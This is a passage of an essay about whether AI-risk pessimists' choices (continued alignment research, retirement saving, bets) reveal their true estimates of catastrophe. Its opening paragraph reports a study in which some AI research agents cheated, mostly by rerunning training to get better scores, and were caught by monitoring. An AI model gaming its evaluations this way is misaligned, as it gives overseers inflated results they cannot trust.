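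Pessimists expect AI systems to miss the hard part of alignment, and this study can't show otherwise, because it covered only faults that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues say the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to work toward when a fault has no benchmark. Even with measurable faults, 2.4% of the 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly rerunning the same training in the hope of a better score. Monitoring caught these attempts, and none became a reported result. There is no score for checking a theory of how a superintelligence will reason. Wentworth and Lorell expect human understanding to remain the bottleneck even with short timelines, because people have to tell real progress from "slop".

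The study does suggest that agents can increasingly supply the 900 person-years of work in Soares's example. That makes the slow pieces matter more, because adding more agents doesn't shorten them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the general point that two teams who write the same paper achieve no more than one team would. Faster agents could still shorten the slow pieces. If an AI could do this kind of conceptual work at ten times human speed, 25 years would become two and a half. But the AI would need to be good at conceptual work, where its mistakes are hardest to notice.

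Projects that give AI agents a well-defined problem are therefore more attractive to start now. With a reliable test for a neglected failure, agents can make hundreds of attempts to fix it in a few days. A precise definition gives them something to prove theorems about. Fine-tuning a current model to score better on an existing benchmark looks like a poor use of a pessimist's year, since an agent can already do it for a few dollars an hour.

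### What if nobody ever uses it?

Theory can go wrong for a long time before anyone notices. One reader of Soares's note said that people reason badly from first principles without feedback from reality, and the history of MIRI's own research gives this some support. Wentworth and Lorell answer that ordinary physical systems can supply the feedback. If a theory of concepts can't explain why people describe a gas by its temperature or a circuit by its wires and transistors, it is wrong, and researchers can find that out without a superintelligence. This is a reasonable test of whether a concept is natural, but passing it is little evidence that an AI will act on the concept.

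Researchers can also reduce the danger by working from different assumptions. A reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wanted a larger share of the field's effort to go to people developing their own approaches, and worried that general hopelessness would discourage them from trying.

The other objection is that foundational work is worth almost nothing if superintelligence arrives before anyone can use it. Suppose a pessimist gives a halt a 5% chance and thinks nothing else could provide the time. To match a practical project that helps with or without a halt, a theory project would have to help twenty times as much if there is one. But the theory could also be used if AI progress slows down by itself, or if a careful company sets AI systems to work on it. If the pessimist gives each of these a 10% chance and all three events are independent, the chance of at least one is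 about 23%, and the theory project has to help only a little over four times as much.

The three cases call for slightly different work. A long halt would give people time to finish an unfinished theory, so leaving them a good question may be enough. An AI system that takes over the research in two years can use only what people have written down clearly, so Duleba's plan to write up Wentworth's ideas may be one of the more urgent jobs in the agenda.

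## Does continued technical work show that pessimists are less certain than they say?

Writing up a theory for successors who may never exist seems a strange use of time for someone nearly sure that humanity will fail. A sceptic could conclude that pessimists who still do technical research privately think it has a fair chance of working. Economists often reason this way about preferences, trusting people's choices over their statements. The same reasoning about beliefs gives a revealed credence, the probability that a person's choices imply.

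The economist Tyler Cowen makes this kind of argument about money. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he complained that few if any of the people who worry about AI buy put options, which pay out when share prices fall below a set level. He suspected that "deep down" they realise it "really won't be that bad after all". The psychologist Paul Bloom describes a similar case in *You can't really bet on doom*. A computer science professor told a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of AI making humanity extinct in about ten years. Bloom asked him whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education, and the professor dodged the question. Bloom guessed that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived.

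The equivalent charge about research is that people who keep looking for something can't be sure it isn't there. This is correct about complete certainty, because no amount of work can improve a chance of exactly zero. But even Yampolskiy's highest estimate of the risk leaves humanity some chance, and Soares's 95% leaves a substantial 5%. The charge must therefore be that people who give humanity a 1% chance would choose differently from people who give it 50%.

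### Why the same choice fits different beliefs

Suppose a researcher can spend a year on alignment research, policy or training newcomers, any of which would slightly raise humanity's odds of survival. The last two columns show the expected number of people the year's work would save, out of the eight billion now alive.

| Year's work | Increase in the odds of survival | Lives saved if the chance of survival is 1% | Lives saved if the chance is 50% |
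|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0.01% | 7,900 | 200,000 |
| Policy | 0.005% | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Training newcomers | 0.002% | 1,600 | 40,000 |

The researcher who sees a 50% chance values each option about 25 times as highly as the researcher who sees a 1% chance does, but they rank the options identically. If they also counted future generations, the number of lives for each option would grow by the same factor, so the ranking would stay the same. Choosing research over policy shows only that a person thinks research does more good or suits them better.

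A job unrelated to AI could lead the two researchers to different choices, but only if it saved between 7,900 and 200,000 lives a year, which few jobs do. If each option raised the odds by only a thousandth as much, that range would fall to about 8 to 200. Someone who could earn and give away $100,000 a year would save about 27 children a year at GiveWell's 2019 estimate of $3,710 each. On these figures, the researcher at 1% should leave and donate, while the one at 50% should stay.

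A pessimist who keeps doing technical research may be more hopeful about humanity's survival than they say, or may think highly of their own research. The choice to continue depends on the chance of survival multiplied by the effect of the work, and an outsider can't separate the two factors.

The ranking can also change when the options help in different futures. With the figures used earlier for a near-certain pessimist (a 5% chance of a halt, a 40% chance of success after one and 0.5% without one), doubling the odds of a halt raises the overall chance of success almost four times as much as doubling the odds of success without one. Working on methods that help only without a halt therefore makes sense for a pessimist who is at least almost four times as effective at that work as in politics, as many mathematicians probably are. The charge that pessimists are less certain than they say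 is more reasonable against someone who would be equally good at both.

### Other reasons to carry on

People also continue with a job for reasons that have little to do with the odds, and each reason predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Comparative advantage | The person moves when a more suitable job appears, even if the odds haven't changed |
| Enjoyment | The person prefers interesting problems to useful ones |
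| Salary and status | The person leaves when the money or the esteem does |
| Habit | The person continues a project after the reason for it has gone |
| Deference to others | The person has two estimates, their own and a more hopeful one that they act on |
| Resolve | The person continues through ordinary setbacks but stops when the evidence of failure becomes compelling |

Gretta Duleba said she returned to technical work because it suited her, which fits comparative advantage and doesn't show how likely she thinks a solution is. Abram Demski continued working on agent foundations after leaving MIRI even though he had no funding at first, so salary doesn't explain his choice well.

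The critics would be partly right if pessimists partly defer to their colleagues. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning leads to a 99% chance of catastrophe, but respected colleagues say 25%. If the researcher gives both estimates equal weight, they should act on 62%. Quoting only the 99% in public would then overstate their overall estimate.

Resolve is harder to interpret. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, argue that people often abandon difficult goals they still value because setbacks convince them that they won't succeed. Someone who has committed to a goal can reasonably demand stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before lowering their estimate of success. For example, a student who hasn't chosen a subject may rule out English after one disastrous essay, but a student who has committed to physics should need more than one bad exam to give it up. She should still take the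 bad exam seriously, study differently and keep track of further failures. If enough accumulate, she should lower her estimate sharply.

Resolve in this sense protects a person's optimism, so it can't explain why someone who already expects to fail carries on. But Morton and Paul also say that a person can sincerely commit to a goal with fairly low expectations, provided they think success is possible. They disagree with philosophers who think a sincere resolution requires believing that one will succeed. A pessimist can therefore sincerely commit to trying while believing the odds are as low as they say.

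A pessimist might instead carry on out of hope, reasoning as if success were likely while believing that it isn't. Morton and Paul are wary of this, comparing it to accepting that a ladder is sound while believing that it isn't. They think hope makes most sense when there are no good alternatives, as in serious illness. Near-certain pessimists could answer that they are in that position, since changing careers wouldn't let them escape extinction. Other philosophers dispute Morton and Paul's account. *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) defends the role of hope, while *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul struggle to connect a person's reasoning before a commitment with their reasoning afterwards.

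They also think that persistence suits people who could recover from failure. A poor student who stays in a course and fails it may lose their funding, so they may need to respond to early warnings even after committing. Researchers who expect superintelligence soon are similarly short of time. They have reason to persist with the goal but quickly abandon any project that isn't working, as MIRI did in 2020 when it stopped relying on the programme it had begun three years earlier.

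### What would be better evidence?

Which version of the problem a researcher works on is more informative than whether they continue technical work at all. Improving current training methods helps mainly if alignment is fairly easy, while studying how minds form concepts prepares for a hard problem. But a thoughtful pessimist may still work on the easy version, because research can achieve more if the problem turns out to be easy.

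Suppose that 30% of near-certain pessimists and 5% of optimists choose the hard version, and the rest choose the easy one. An observer who starts out thinking that a researcher is equally likely to be a pessimist or an optimist should become 86% confident that the researcher is a pessimist if they work on the hard version, and 42% confident if they work on the easy one. Work on the hard version therefore supports a claim of pessimism much more than work on the easy version undermines it.

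Other choices bear on different probabilities:

| Evidence | What it bears on | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the hard version of the problem | The chance that alignment is very hard | Fairly strongly |
| Choosing the easy version | The same | Weakly |
| Ending retirement saving, or borrowing heavily | The chance that money will be useful decades from now | Moderately |
| Buying or avoiding put options | The chance of a market crash early enough to collect | Weakly |
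| Changes in effort over time | How much the person thinks their work can still change | Weakly to moderately, since habits and tastes stay the same but health may not |
| Public wagers | The dated risk on the day the bet ends | Strongly if the stakes are large and the terms harsh, otherwise weakly |

Cowen's put-option test is weak because the options pay off only in a particular kind of disaster. The journalist Tom Chivers thinks AI will probably make the economy boom but might kill everyone, so a bet against shares would probably lose money or pay out when nobody could collect. Cowen replied that in many bad scenarios things would go visibly wrong early enough for the owner to sell the options. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them and keeping the rest of one's money in shares. He gives worriers no credit for owning AI shares, since those would earn a normal return even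 if the worriers were wrong about AI.

His suggestion makes sense for someone who expects a slow disaster, but Soares expects the first serious attempt by a superintelligence to succeed, and there may be no crash beforehand. Suppose someone sees a 54% chance of catastrophe within ten years and thinks one catastrophe in ten would begin with a crash while the markets still worked. Leaving ordinary crashes aside, their options have about a 5% chance of paying off. They would break even only if the payoff were nearly 19 times what they spent, so they could be very worried and still refuse the bet.

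Borrowing is a cleaner test of pessimists' certainty than continued technical work. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the risk of extinction from AI should raise interest rates after inflation, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. They read low rates as a sign that investors do not expect transformative AI within ten years, and point out that anyone who disagrees can borrow cheaply. But they also find that interest rates have moved with later economic growth, so someone who borrows heavily might be expecting a boom rather than extinction.

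### Soares's retirement savings

How much a pessimist saves is better evidence of their beliefs than how they invest it. Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), a repost of a piece from the previous November, models a person dividing their money between spending, bonds and shares. In the model, a higher chance of doom is a reason to spend more now, but it doesn't change how the person should split their savings between bonds and shares. The effect on spending is smaller for people who are very averse to risk.

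To see how large the effect could be, suppose someone works for 30 years and then lives for 20 in retirement, with no pension and savings that only keep pace with inflation. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. When it is 1, a 10% rise in spending is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. When it is 3, the same rise is worth much more to the poor person, so people save more to avoid being poor in old age.

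| Chance of reaching retirement | Share of pay to save if risk aversion is 1 | Share of pay to save if risk aversion is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% | 35% |
| 5% | 3% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 13% |

A reader of *You can't really bet on doom* argued that someone who gives the universe a 5% chance of surviving should plan for that 5%, because they would need their savings if it survived. Similarly, someone who sees only a 5% chance of reaching retirement might reasonably save a fifth of their pay.

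Everyone in the table saves something, though, while Soares says he has paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade. He may not have needed to, since he still has an account from his time at Google. Assuming a risk aversion of 1, he should stop adding to his savings once his chance of reaching retirement falls below 50% if they would already cover half of his current spending in retirement, or below 10% if they would cover only a tenth. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. According to the Lithuanian broadcaster TV3's *„Nustojau taupyti pensijai“* ("I stopped saving for retirement"), online critics mocked him as a millionaire who talks about not saving, but there is no public information about his wealth.

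His decision to stop saving for retirement supports his claim that the dated risk is high. Publicity is an unlikely motive, since he seems to have made the decision around 2016 and the interview in which he discussed it came out on 21 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026). But the decision is little evidence for his conditional risk of 95%, because someone who was certain that superintelligence would kill everyone if built, and equally certain that governments would prevent it from being built, should save as usual.

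Elon Musk also thinks people needn't save for retirement, for the opposite reason. In January 2026 he predicted that technology would make such savings "irrelevant" by creating abundance, as Mint reported. So refusing to save shows at most that a person expects the money to be of little use later.

If a pessimist saves money, this is only weak evidence that they don't believe what they say. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that people who know they will die soon barely change their spending, apart from medical costs and some moderate effects on giving and investment. Pessimists also face social pressure to save, because a policymaker may stop listening to someone who has emptied a pension fund and bought a bunker. Bloom's professor could therefore have been sincere about his 99% and still put money aside every month.

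### Yudkowsky's bet and his effort

Yudkowsky has a 13-year bet on human extinction with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan gave him $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030. Paying Yudkowsky first avoids the problem that nobody could collect winnings after extinction.

If Yudkowsky cared only about the money, the bet was worth taking only if he put the risk of extinction by 2030 above about 35%. At 2% interest after inflation, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years, so borrowing it for a promised $200 makes sense only if the chance of having to repay is below 65%. Someone who put the risk at 99% would have been willing to promise nearly $13,000, so his promise of $200 doesn't show whether his estimate was closer to 35% or 99%. He might also have been willing to lose $100 to make a point.

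Changes in his effort are also hard to interpret. In April 2022 he described working "a little less hard", and a critic might say that someone who truly thought the chance of survival had fallen to 0.1% would have cut back much more. But if a person thinks they can achieve even a small part of the gain from doubling those odds, the work may still be worth far more than the leisure they would get by stopping. His burnout would also have been a reason to rest whatever the odds.

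Bets on nearer events avoid some of these problems. *You can't really bet on doom* recommends them partly because someone who bets on catastrophe can be right about the danger but wrong about the date. A pessimist who wins several bets about what AI systems will do next year gives others a reason to take their model of AI seriously, though the model could still be wrong about superintelligence.

### Do pessimists exaggerate?

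Some critics suspect that pessimists exaggerate their worry because gloom gets attention. *Chuyên gia an toàn AI ngừng tiết kiệm hưu trí* ("AI safety expert stops saving for retirement"), on the Vietnamese site Soha, says that Soares and Yudkowsky's alarming stories have brought them press coverage, book deals and access to politicians. That is true, but they would have received this attention whether or not they were sincere.

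Other critics question the AI companies' motives. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports that the investor Michael Burry called their push for a slowdown "self-serving" because it makes their products look powerful and holds back competitors. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* notes that most of the staff who predict doom keep building AI, and suggests marketing and ego as motives. These criticisms are about people who put the risk nearer 10% than 99%, so they are weak evidence about near-certain pessimists. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could sincerely stay at an AI company because they think it will do better with them there.

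In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander replied that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Some people have also given up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic, and Zvi Mowshowitz later reported that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. Sacrifices like these are good evidence that someone is seriously worried, but a person who put the risk at 30% might make them too.

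If Soares were exaggerating for attention, his estimates should have become more pessimistic as his audience grew. But a colleague says that Soares gave humanity a 5% chance in 2014, long before the book. That is about as pessimistic as his recent public figure, although he was more hopeful for a while in between. The book's title is better evidence of exaggeration, because it is stronger than the "most likely outcome" that Soares described to Mounk.

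Pessimism could also be an excuse to stop trying. If so, we would expect pessimists to do less without taking up anything else, and they might start to say that the goal was never worth much. Morton and Paul call the latter "sour grapes", as when a doctoral student with poor results decides that scholarship is overrated. MIRI doesn't fit this pattern, because it replaced most of its research with another demanding programme and still says that humanity will eventually need a technical solution. An individual who resigns, announces that alignment is hopeless and takes an ordinary job is harder to judge, because they would do the same whether they had lost hope or were just tired.

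### What an observer can infer

If a pessimist still does alignment research, an observer can infer that they don't think success is impossible and that they value the work more than whatever they gave up to do it, but not that they privately expect to succeed. Considering their other choices as well slightly narrows the range of beliefs they might hold. A theorist who works on the hard version of the problem, has stopped saving and has borrowed against their house probably believes something close to what they say.

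Even that theorist's choices couldn't show whether they put the conditional risk at 95% or 99.5%. To find out, someone would have to ask which job offers they would refuse. A researcher could say, for example, how many lives a year another job would have to save before they took it, and how much they think their own work raises humanity's odds of survival. If those two answers together imply a 20% chance of survival and the researcher has been saying 1%, then one of the answers or the 1% is wrong, and the researcher is the best person to work out which.

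If a researcher's behavior were inconsistent with their stated probability of failure, that would be a reason to trust the probability less. It would not be evidence that alignment is easier than they say, because their arguments for expecting failure don't depend on whether they act on them.
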